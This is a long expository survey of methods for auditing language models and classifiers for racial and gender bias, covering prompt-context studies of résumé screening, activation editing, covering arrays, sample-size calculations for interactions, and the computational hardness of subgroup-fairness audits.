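Context can matter even when the job stays the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Names and pronouns signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction against bias could remove demographic gaps in tests like this. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the instruction would still work in a prompt more like a real employer's.

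They tried four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stronger warning, which forbids discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a long statement about judging skills and experience, which warns against favouring any group

To make the prompt realistic, they added a company's name, text about its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes a job location. In some tests they also told the model that the job had more than 200 applicants and that only about the top 10% should get an interview.

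The table gives the gaps in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates or women.

| Gap in percentage points | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta's details | Gender, simple prompt | Gender, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
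| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

With the simple prompt, a tester would have passed nearly all of these models. With Meta's details, every model favoured Black candidates, most by a wide margin. The text about people from varied backgrounds on Meta's careers page does not fully explain this gap, which persisted in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when Karvonen and Marks deleted that text from the prompt, and also appeared with details from Palantir.

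The instruction that gave one model its smallest racial gap could give another its largest. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o's gap was 1.3 points, the smallest of its four, while Claude's was 11.3 points, the largest of its four. The gap also depended on the response format. When Gemini wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its gap fell to almost zero, but it returned to about seven points when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks describe this as bias that vanishes and comes back. That description fits Gemini well but GPT-4o less well, since GPT-4o's gap was still about four points with reasoning and rose only to about five.

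The models' explanations did not reveal this reliance. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Different acceptance rates may explain part of the effect. With the simple prompt, Mistral accepted 87% of candidates, so few were close enough to the cut-off for a small bias to change the decision. With Meta's details it accepted only 40%, and many more candidates were probably borderline. The same bias in an internal score could therefore produce a much larger gap with Meta's details than with the simple prompt.

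Comparing odds partly corrects for the difference in acceptance rates. Mistral's average rates imply that a Black candidate's odds of an interview were 1.19 times a White candidate's with the simple prompt and 1.63 times with Meta's details. For Gemini, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.40. The stricter cut-off may explain some of these increases, but probably not all of them.

### Editing the model's internal representation

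Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the four open models from using race and gender at all. At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations separately for two groups, such as Black and White people in a set of synthetic examples, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". They did the same for gender.

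While the model reads a résumé, the method measures how far each activation v lies along each direction u and moves it to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where the sum covers the race and gender directions. After this edit, a Black and a White candidate look alike along the race direction, and the rest of the activation stays roughly as it was.

With Meta's details, the edit reduced the average racial gap to 0.6 points or less in all four models, and average gender gaps were at most 2.4 points. The edit also worked when the résumés signalled race more subtly, by listing an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. Gemma-3 12B favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and the White ones by 2.1 points after it. General ability fell modestly, with scores on a broad knowledge exam dropping by between 0.1 and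 3.7 points.

The averages somewhat overstate the method's success because they are signed, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap averaged only 0.7 points, but it favoured women by 5.4 points with the request to check hidden assumptions and men by 3.2 points with the long fairness statement. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Chance could explain some of this, since the 5.4-point gap reflects 124 interviews for women and 112 for men, out of 222 each.

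The edit can also change how selective a model is. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap alone would have left the rate between 48% and 59%. An employer using the method would need to check how many candidates the model now accepts, as well as whether it treats them equally.

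### The wording of the job advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the job title fixed and changed the language of the advert. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts. In each pair, one advert used inclusive phrases, such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome". The other used what they call *coded exclusion*, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style" that can favour people from privileged backgrounds without mentioning race. Six small open models then acted as recruiters and rated how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate.

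| Average recommendation, from 1 to 10 | Inclusive advert | Coded advert | Gap from White, inclusive | Gap from White, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | | |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | +1.29 | +0.09 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | +1.10 | +0.53 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | +1.22 | +0.25 |

In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's pooled results, non-White candidates scored higher than White candidates when the adverts had no coded language. The coded adverts lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores, which removed most of that advantage but did not put non-White candidates behind. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say that coded language penalises non-White candidates. Mistral's results are an important exception to the pooled pattern, because it rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with the coded adverts.

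The gap did reverse when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in the job. Black personas were 0.37 points more interested than White personas in the inclusive adverts and 0.54 points less interested in the coded ones. The gap averages less than 0.1 points across the two kinds of advert, so a test that mixed them would find almost no effect of race.

To separate the effect of the wording from that of race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the job-seeker test without stating a race. Interest fell from 8.18 with inclusive adverts to 7.45 with coded ones. Adding the Black label raised interest by 0.30 points with inclusive adverts and lowered it by 0.57 with coded ones. Adding the White label made almost no difference with either, which suggests that the models treated a person of unstated race much like a White person.

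These differences are less clearly a fault. If a company advertises that it welcomes candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, a recruiter might reasonably recommend it more strongly to a Black candidate. A Black job seeker might also have good reason to be wary of a company that wants a "seamless cultural fit". An invariance test assumes that race should not affect the answer, but the wording of these adverts may make race somewhat relevant. Race also mattered more because the candidate's profile contained no qualifications or experience, so a model given a full résumé might react less.

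In a separate experiment on gender, the researchers compared adverts that used *agentic* words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with adverts that used *communal* words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". As recruiters, the models gave women 6.72 for the agentic adverts and 7.53 for the communal ones, while men's scores rose only from 6.85 to 7.11. Women went from slightly behind men to 0.42 points ahead. The job titles also differed, with titles like Regional Director in the agentic adverts and Patient Care Coordinator in the communal ones. But women's scores still rose by 0.69 points when the models were given only the descriptions, and titles alone had no significant effect.

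Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that the change was significant for women and not for men. An interaction requires the two changes to differ from each other, which this result does not establish. A rough calculation from their p-values puts the difference about two standard errors from zero, or about three after adjusting for how high each model's scores tend to be. The interaction is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value of 0.00007 for women alone suggests.

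They also tested whether race and gender interact, and found no evidence of it. Black women and Black men had almost the same interest in the coded adverts, 6.80 and 6.78. No racial group had a gender difference above 0.16 points, so the measured race-by-gender contrast between any two groups cannot exceed 0.32. The race-by-wording contrast between Black and White personas was about 0.9.

This null result applies only to the job-seeker role, where gender had already made little difference. It does not contradict the résumé audit by An and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 judged other people and scored Black men lowest. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that their adverts, designed to carry racial cues, may have limited the effect of gender. They did not test race and gender together using the agentic and communal adverts, where an interaction with gender seems more likely.

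### Context effects created by the test

The question's format is also part of the context. A benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side. If so, differences in question format might explain many of the contradictions between audits. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models and applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

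The researchers found no clear difference between the rating gap and the ranking gap for Black and White job applicants. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Because that interval was wide enough to include a reversal of the size in the benchmark, the researchers collected more hiring rankings. The larger sample ruled out any penalty for Black applicants above 0.052 rank positions, while the largest penalty in the benchmark was 0.067. In lending and triage, the data could not rule out a penalty of that size.

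Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models tied them every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models were probably just following an instruction that allowed equal ranks for equal applications, so the ties are weak evidence that ranking removes racial bias. To learn anything about race from rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of different quality and rotate the names among them. Because ties were allowed, their result does not rule out a reversal when models have to choose a strict order.

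A tester can easily create a context effect by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, a racial gap seemed to appear. But they had tried the new wordings on only some combinations of names and applications, and the weaker applications happened to get Black names. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39. The original test had used every name with every application, so the difference in application strength looked like an effect of the new wording.

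The remedy is to use the same inputs in both contexts and calculate the difference between the two gaps directly. Karvonen and Marks nearly did this. Their published rates imply that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini received 111 résumés with the simple prompt and 120 with Meta's details. Nine extra résumés are too few to produce the increase in Claude's or Gemini's racial gap, even if every decision on them had favoured the Black candidate.

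Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial biases in their data to test whether their method would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Checks like these make their null result for hiring fairly convincing for the prompts they used. Those prompts were short and had no company description, much like the simple prompts that showed almost no racial gap in Karvonen and Marks.

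## What it costs to cover combinations

For k attributes with v values each, changing one attribute at a time from a single baseline takes 1 + k(v − 1) profiles, while testing every combination takes vᵏ. Ten attributes therefore take 11 and 1,024 profiles if each has two values, as mentioned earlier, and 31 and 1,048,576 if each has four. These counts are for a single context, so a tester who uses 50 job adverts and runs each version five times must multiply them by 250.

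### Covering arrays

Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. They often use a *covering array* of *strength* t, which is a list of profiles in which every combination of values of any t attributes appears at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example of strength two for four two-valued settings: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Any two columns contain all four pairs (00, 01, 10 and 11).

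Six profiles are enough to cover every pair of ten two-valued attributes, here labelled A to J:

| Profile | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
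| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This construction comes from Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. The first profile is all zeros, which covers 00 for every pair. Each attribute has a 1 in a different set of three of the other five profiles, and there are ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, because 3 + 3 is more than 5, so 11 appears. Each set also includes a profile that the other lacks, so 10 and 01 appear.

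The array is smaller than the 11-profile flip test because each profile covers 45 pairs at once. It also grows very slowly. By the formula that Lawrence and colleagues give, ten profiles cover every pair of up to 126 two-valued attributes. Greater strength costs more, but for ten attributes it is still far cheaper than testing everything:

| Combinations covered, ten two-valued attributes | Fewest profiles |
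|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 |
| Threes | 12 |
| Fours | 24 |
| Fives | 48–56 |
| Sixes | 96–116 |
| All ten | 1,024 |

Where the table gives a range, mathematicians have not yet found the exact minimum. Attributes with many values quickly increase the number of profiles needed, because each combination of values within a given set of attributes needs its own profile. The Indian personas of Rahul and colleagues have 31 caste and community labels and six classes, so covering every combination of these two attributes takes at least 186 profiles.

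### What a covering array can miss

Suppose a deterministic model's output depends on at most t attributes in a given context. If changing those attributes ever changes the output, at least two settings of them give different outputs. An array of strength t contains both settings, so at least two of its profiles will receive different outputs. If a tester sees the same output for every profile, then under this assumption the model ignores the attributes in that context.

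The limit of t applies to the total number of attributes the model uses, not to the number in each effect. Suppose a model adds two points for attribute A and two for F, and subtracts two for B and two for E. These cancel in every row of the six-profile array, so all six profiles get the same score. The array misses the effects because the model uses four attributes and the array has strength two. The model has no interactions, so flipping A alone from the baseline would change the score. A tester should therefore run the single flips too, which brings the total to 16 profiles.

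A stronger array can still miss interactions of a higher order than its strength. Lawrence and colleagues note that the profiles with an even number of 1s form an array of strength one less than the number of attributes. For ten attributes, that is 512 profiles with strength nine. A model that marks down every profile with an odd number of 1s would give all 512 the same score, so testing them would not reveal the penalty. Such a model is unlikely, but a rule against one combination of three attributes is plausible, and six profiles contain at most 720 of the 960 possible three-attribute combinations.

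An array also doesn't locate the cause of a difference. If only profile 2 gets a low score, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible. The tester can rule out the 30 pairs that also appear in profiles with normal scores, which leaves 15. Flipping each attribute of profile 2 in turn would usually identify the responsible combination in ten more runs, since the score should recover only when a flip breaks up that combination. Engineers treat this as a separate task. NIST's *Our Research Program* lists fault localisation as its own research area, and *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) mentions *locating arrays*, a more demanding kind of covering array that engineers use to screen wireless networks.

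### How many factors trigger a software fault

Engineers accept these gaps because most known software faults need only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, of recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of 109 faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

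NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. It acknowledges that doing so does not guarantee finding every defect. An earlier NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data "certainly not conclusive".

The evidence is biased because it covers only faults that somebody noticed and described. A fault that needs eight conditions may never have occurred, or may have left a report too confusing to use. The recall study discarded 233 of its 342 cases because they lacked detail. However, Kuhn and colleagues point out that unclear browser and server reports sometimes led researchers to count too many conditions.

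Testing all pairs of inputs also did less well on NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. This program resembles an AI system more than the others do. The tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning error, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

The rule may not hold for language models, mainly because they fail for different reasons than conventional software does. NASA (2012) illustrates a typical software fault with a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. In the code, this would be one "if" statement inside another, with the bug in the inner branch. Programmers rarely nest many such statements, so few faults need many conditions. A trained model has no comparable branches and combines many input features at once. Even a cut-off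 on a simple sum can make a decision depend on five attributes together, as in the earlier example of five two-point deductions.

### Evidence from trained models

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They changed the image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four strengths for each change. That gives 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a mild blur and a few misread characters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown".

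Two of the four models, both versions of Qwen, failed under at least one combination on between 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so the problem would hardly have shown up in an average. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, so noise explains little of this.

Pairwise covering arrays did poorly. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors, so 25 tests could cover every pair of settings. These tests found only 53–57% of the affected questions, while trying the strongest changes first found 65–68% with the same number of tests. Testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%, but this requires thorough testing of those models first. Many of the failures probably depended on a particular combination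 of settings for three or four factors, which pairwise coverage is not guaranteed to include.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) found a much simpler pattern in averages. The researchers measured accuracy on four image tasks and one language task under one or two changes at a time, then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict accuracy under three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs. For example, with three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, 125 of the 216 tests involve all three changes.

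The two results are compatible because accuracy averaged over many inputs can follow a low-order pattern even while individual inputs fail under unusual combinations. Low-order tests are therefore probably enough to estimate a model's accuracy in rain and fog, but not to determine whether any group of applicants is treated unfairly. Arif and colleagues also suggest that three changes are likely to be independent if every pair is. That is reasonable for blur and brightness, but it would fail for a model whose output depends on whether the number of changes is odd.

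These experiments show that the interaction rule for software is a weak basis for deciding how many attributes to cover when testing a trained model. However, none of them concerns race or gender, and a typing error affects a model differently from a demographic label.

### Sample sizes for interactions

The counts so far are for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. If outputs vary between runs, one run per profile is weak evidence. If harmless rewording changes 14.1% of answers, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and the changes are independent, comparing the first profile of the six-row array with the other five would produce a false alarm about half the time.

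The tester therefore needs repeated runs, and needs more of them to estimate an interaction than to estimate an average flip effect. Gelman (2023) derives how many more in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose a tester divides N runs equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and the outputs in each group have standard deviation σ.

The average flip effect of gender is the mean for women minus the mean for men. Each mean uses N/2 runs, so its variance is σ²/(N/2), and

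standard error of the average effect = √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction contrast combines four means of N/4 runs each. Their variances are 4σ²/N, and variances add whether the means are added or subtracted:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so measuring an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. The fourfold increase agrees with the earlier comparison of quartets and pairs, because a tester needs twice as many quartets as pairs and each quartet takes twice as many runs.

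A study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that statistically significant estimates of that interaction will be more than three times too large on average. An and colleagues could detect an interaction of 0.459 points in GPT-3.5's résumé scores because they used about 361,000 résumés. With a sixteenth as many, the standard error would have been about 0.32 points, and they could not have distinguished the interaction from zero.

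The factor of sixteen applies when an attribute affects everyone and the effect varies modestly between groups. It does not apply to Model B, the hiring model that deducts eight points only from Black women. Model B's average gender effect is −4, because half the applicants are White and lose nothing, and its interaction is −8. The interaction is twice as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, so both take the same number of runs to detect.

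The same is true of rules that need more attributes. If every profile is equally common, each attribute added to the rule halves the average flip effect, so the tester needs four times as many runs. The contrast for all the attributes together stays at eight points, but its standard error doubles, which has the same result. If σ is 10 points, the totals for an 80% chance of detection are:

| Attributes the eight-point rule needs | Total runs |
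|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 196 |
| 3 | 784 |
| 5 | 12,544 |

A tester who already suspects one profile needs only 49 runs to compare it directly with an unaffected profile, however many attributes define the suspected one. Using the same résumés for every profile reduces the number of runs further, because the differences between résumés cancel and σ shrinks. But a tester who doesn't suspect a particular profile must either spread the runs over many profiles or make many direct comparisons, which require stricter error control as their number grows.

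### Cheaper searches and their assumptions

In *Scalable Intersectional Bias Auditing in Vision-Language Models through Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Bin, Choi and colleagues (2026) use covering arrays to choose combinations of identities, generate a picture of a person for each combination, and ask a model questions such as whether the person is a child. Their conference poster lists six kinds of attribute, including age, disability and appearance, and reports larger disparities for combinations of three attributes than for single attributes. Part of that increase could be chance, because one of their measures, the largest difference in accuracy between groups, tends to rise when a tester compares more and smaller groups.

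The poster's example reduces eight combinations of gender, disability and appearance to four: disabled thin men, non-disabled fat men, disabled fat women and non-disabled thin women. Every pair of attribute values appears, but only the women are either disabled and fat or non-disabled and thin. If the model did worse on people with those two combinations, the results would show a gap between men and women even if the model ignored gender. The method also assumes that the image generator depicts each combination correctly and changes nothing else that matters.

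Another way to save runs is to predict which combinations are worth testing. In *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for groups on which a classifier makes large errors. One dataset has 20 two-valued attributes, such as features of a face, which gives about one million combinations, and the other has 25, which gives about 34 million. They trained a model to predict the error from the attributes, then trained a generator to propose combinations with high predicted error. The generator found many more high-error groups than a decision-tree search, including groups that they had kept out of the training data.

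This assumes that similar combinations have similar errors. In Xu and colleagues' example, a model does badly on men aged 16 to 20 and 22 to 29, which suggests that it will also do badly on men aged 21. A rule that affects one combination but no similar ones can't be inferred this way. The data are also sparse. The face dataset has about 200,000 images, or fewer than one for every five possible combinations, so the error for a rare group may be based on a single picture. A high error is also not always a failure of invariance, since some groups' pictures may be harder to classify.

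*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words or sentences in an input that jointly determine a model's output. It deletes different sets of words and records how the output changes. For example, in "Her acting never fails to impress", the positive meaning comes from "never" and "fails" together. An auditor could apply the same mathematics to attributes by switching each attribute between two values instead of deleting words.

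SPEX uses the decomposition that O'Donnell describes, in which the output is a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A thousand features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such terms, far too many to estimate. The method assumes that only a few are large and that those few involve a small number of features. It then works in three steps:

1. It chooses inputs so that the results combine all the terms into 256 sums. If few terms are large, many of these sums contain just one of them.
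2. It repeats the queries with some features switched. Switching a feature reverses the sign of every term that includes it, so the pattern of reversals identifies the features in the large term. By switching groups of features chosen from an error-correcting code, SPEX needs about 5 log₂ n repeats for n features, or 50 for a thousand features, to identify any term with up to five.
3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which often leaves other sums with only one large term, and continues until it finds no more.

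Kang and colleagues run the whole procedure three times, forming the sums differently each time. This takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n queries, or roughly 38,000 for a thousand features. With the same settings, ten attributes would take almost 13,000 queries, although testing each of the 1,024 profiles once would give a complete answer. The method uses fewer queries than testing every profile once there are about 14 features.

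In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by a further factor of ten. They assume that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations of the same features usually matter too. They query the model on random sets of words, fit decision trees to the results, and use the trees to identify the important combinations. To support the assumption, they took the largest terms for 20 inputs and checked how often removing one feature from a term left another of the largest terms. The average was above 80%. But removing the only feature from a single-feature term leaves the constant term, which is nearly always large, so the average would be high even if few combinations of two or more features followed the pattern.

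Whether the assumption suits an audit depends on the rule. A deduction for Black women over 50 produces terms of equal size for each attribute, each pair and all three together, so ProxySPEX should handle it well. But the classifier that accepts only Black men and White women has a large term for race and gender together and none for either alone. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do worse on such functions, and signed averages miss them too.

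Both methods measure success by how much of the variation in the output they reproduce. A rule that rejects one profile in 1,024 accounts for very little variation, so a close overall fit could leave it out. Choosing queries cleverly does not solve this problem. If a model rejects one unknown profile among the roughly one million that 20 attributes produce, every other query returns "accept" and rules out only the profile tested. The tester has to try about half a million profiles on average to find the rejected one.

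### Choosing inputs instead of collecting them

An auditor who can choose the inputs has large advantages over one who has only records of past decisions, for example in testing rare groups. If three independent attributes each occur in 10% of applicants, only one applicant in 1,000 has all three. An auditor working from past decisions would need about 50,000 records to find 50 of these applicants, while one who chooses the inputs can write 50 matching résumés. Image datasets also contain few examples of rare combinations, which is why Bin and colleagues and *SocialCounterfactuals* (2024) both use generated pictures.

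Testers who choose their own inputs can also separate attributes that usually occur together. If nearly all the women in a set of records applied for nursing jobs and nearly all the men for engineering jobs, analyzing those records can't reliably show whether the model responded to gender or to job. A tester can instead send the same application for both jobs under both genders.

The advantage is greatest for patterns that don't show up in any small combination of attributes. Suppose an auditor is considering 100 attributes, and the model accepts an applicant only if an odd number of ten particular ones are present. If the attributes are independent and each is present in half the records, no set of nine or fewer has any relationship with the decision, and there are about 17 trillion sets of ten to check. Algebra can still identify the ten if the records are perfectly clean, but with noisy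 records the problem is so difficult that cryptographers have designed encryption schemes around it.

A tester who can query the model needs only 101 runs, one for any starting profile and one for each of the 100 flips. The ten attributes are the ones whose flips reverse the decision. If the outputs are noisy, the tester can repeat each flip several times and take the majority result.

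## Searching a population for a mistreated subgroup

An auditor cannot always choose a model's inputs. A bank might hand over a year of loan decisions, along with each applicant's race, gender and age, but refuse access to the model. The auditor then cannot change an applicant's attributes and rerun the model, and can only compare outcomes between groups of real applicants. With many attributes, there may be millions of groups to compare.

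The *audit class* is the collection of subgroups that an auditing method can search. A common choice is all *conjunctions*, groups that share particular values of one or more attributes, such as women, Black women or Black women over 50. The class can't include every possible set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, so an auditor who could pick that set after seeing the model's errors would fail every imperfect model.

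### Weighting each gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A model passes if, for every subgroup g in the audit class,

Pr[in g] × |Pr[accepted] − Pr[accepted | in g]| ≤ γ,

where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. They apply the same formula to false positives by looking only at people whose correct answer is "no". Multicalibration, a related idea from the same period, concerns the accuracy of predicted probabilities.

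Suppose γ is 0.01 and a model accepts 60% of all applicants but only 10% of a group that makes up 1% of them. Multiplying the group's 50-point gap by its share of applicants gives 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, which is below γ, so the model passes. A six-point gap for 20% of applicants gives 0.012, so the model fails. If a group makes up less than 1% of applicants, the model can't fail because of how it treats that group, since no gap can exceed 100 points.

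Weighting by population share means that small groups cause few false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 people, a group with a 1% share has 100 members, and its acceptance rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. A group with a 0.1% share has ten members and a standard error of up to 16 points. Weighting shrinks these errors to 0.05 and 0.016 points, which lets an auditor check an enormous class of groups with a moderate amount of data. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, so 20 attributes need about twice as many records as ten, even though they produce a thousand times as many profiles.

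### Why finding a group means predicting the decision

The search can be slow even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants. Black women make up 25% of the pool, and the model accepts 20% of them and 60% of everyone else. Their acceptance rate is 30 points below the overall rate. Weighted by their share of the pool, that gap is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Someone who knows only each applicant's race and gender, and guesses "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else, would be right 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 65% of the time. That is 15 points better than a coin toss, or twice the weighted gap.

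The same holds for any group when the model accepts half of all applicants. Let the group's share be α and its acceptance rate be ½ − β, and guess "rejected" inside the group and "accepted" outside it:

1. The correct guesses inside the group are its rejected members, who make up α(½ + β) of all applicants.
2. The correct guesses outside it are all the accepted applicants except those in the group, or ½ − α(½ − β).
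3. Adding the two gives an accuracy of ½ + 2αβ.

A group with a weighted gap of γ therefore gives a rule that is right with probability ½ + 2γ. Conversely, any rule that is right with probability ½ + η picks out a group with a weighted gap of η/2. If the model favours the group, the rule makes the opposite guesses.

Learning theorists call the search for such a rule *weak agnostic learning*. It is "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to predict the decisions perfectly, and "weak" because the rule found only has to beat chance by some margin.

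Plain accuracy is a poor way to find mistreated groups when the model accepts far more or fewer than half of applicants. If it accepts 90% overall but only 60% of some group, guessing "rejected" for everyone in that group would be wrong 60% of the time, despite the 30-point gap. The auditor can fix this by adding 0.9 to a proposed group's score for each rejected member and subtracting 0.1 for each accepted one. Dividing the score by the number of applicants in the whole population gives the weighted gap. Much standard learning software can search for a high-scoring group, because it lets users weight some errors more heavily than others.

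### Hard cases for every fast method

The equivalence means that auditing is as hard as agnostic learning. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even when some conjunction correctly predicts 99% of the labels, it is NP-hard to find a *halfspace*, a weighted sum of the attributes with a cut-off, that gets 51% right. No algorithm can do this quickly on every dataset unless a large family of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy. Searching only for conjunctions is no easier, since every conjunction is also a halfspace. On some datasets, a fast auditor would do no better than guessing even if the model rejected nearly everyone in one group and accepted nearly everyone else.

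These results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of attributes, so they matter less for small audits. Ten two-valued attributes produce 59,048 conjunctions, because each attribute can take either value or be ignored, and a laptop can check them all. The size weighting also reduces the number of groups to check. If attributes are independent and split the population evenly, a conjunction of seven attributes covers only 0.8% of people and can't violate a limit of 0.01. With 40 such attributes, the auditor could stop at combinations of six and check about 268 million groups instead of 12 quintillion. The search becomes hard again when most people share the same value of many attributes, because a long conjunction such as "not disabled, not a veteran, not an immigrant" may still cover most of the population.

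The search remains hard even when the data are well behaved. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied normally distributed attributes, with subgroups defined by halfspaces. They proved that no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find an unfairly treated subgroup, or even to detect that one exists, if a problem used in cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. They did find a workable method for halfspaces whose cut-off is the average score, each of which contains half of the population.

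Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, then showed that even in this easier case, no method stays fast if the required precision increases quickly enough with the number of attributes. The 2024 method is fast for any fixed precision.

### Ordinary learning methods as auditors

Machine learning works well in practice on many problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so if logistic regression or a neural network can predict a model's decisions from the protected attributes, it has found a group that the model treats differently. To check the finding, the auditor only has to calculate that group's acceptance rate, preferably on records that the search did not use.

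A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a mistreated subgroup. Hsu and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for using linear regression as the auditor, because it is not guaranteed to find a violation. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and White women, a linear regression on race and gender gives both a weight of zero and finds no group. Black women have a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, more than twelve times a limit of 0.01. A regression without interaction terms has the same weakness as a signed average of single flips. Adding a column for the product of race and gender would solve the problem in this case, but the person running the audit would first have to suspect that pair.

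### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used automated auditing to train fairer models, in a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner picks a classifier that minimises its errors plus penalties for any groups the auditor has flagged. The auditor then searches for the group with the largest weighted gap and flags it if the gap exceeds γ. Each program responds to the average of the other's past choices, so the learner can't fix one group by going back to mistreating another. The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from every round.

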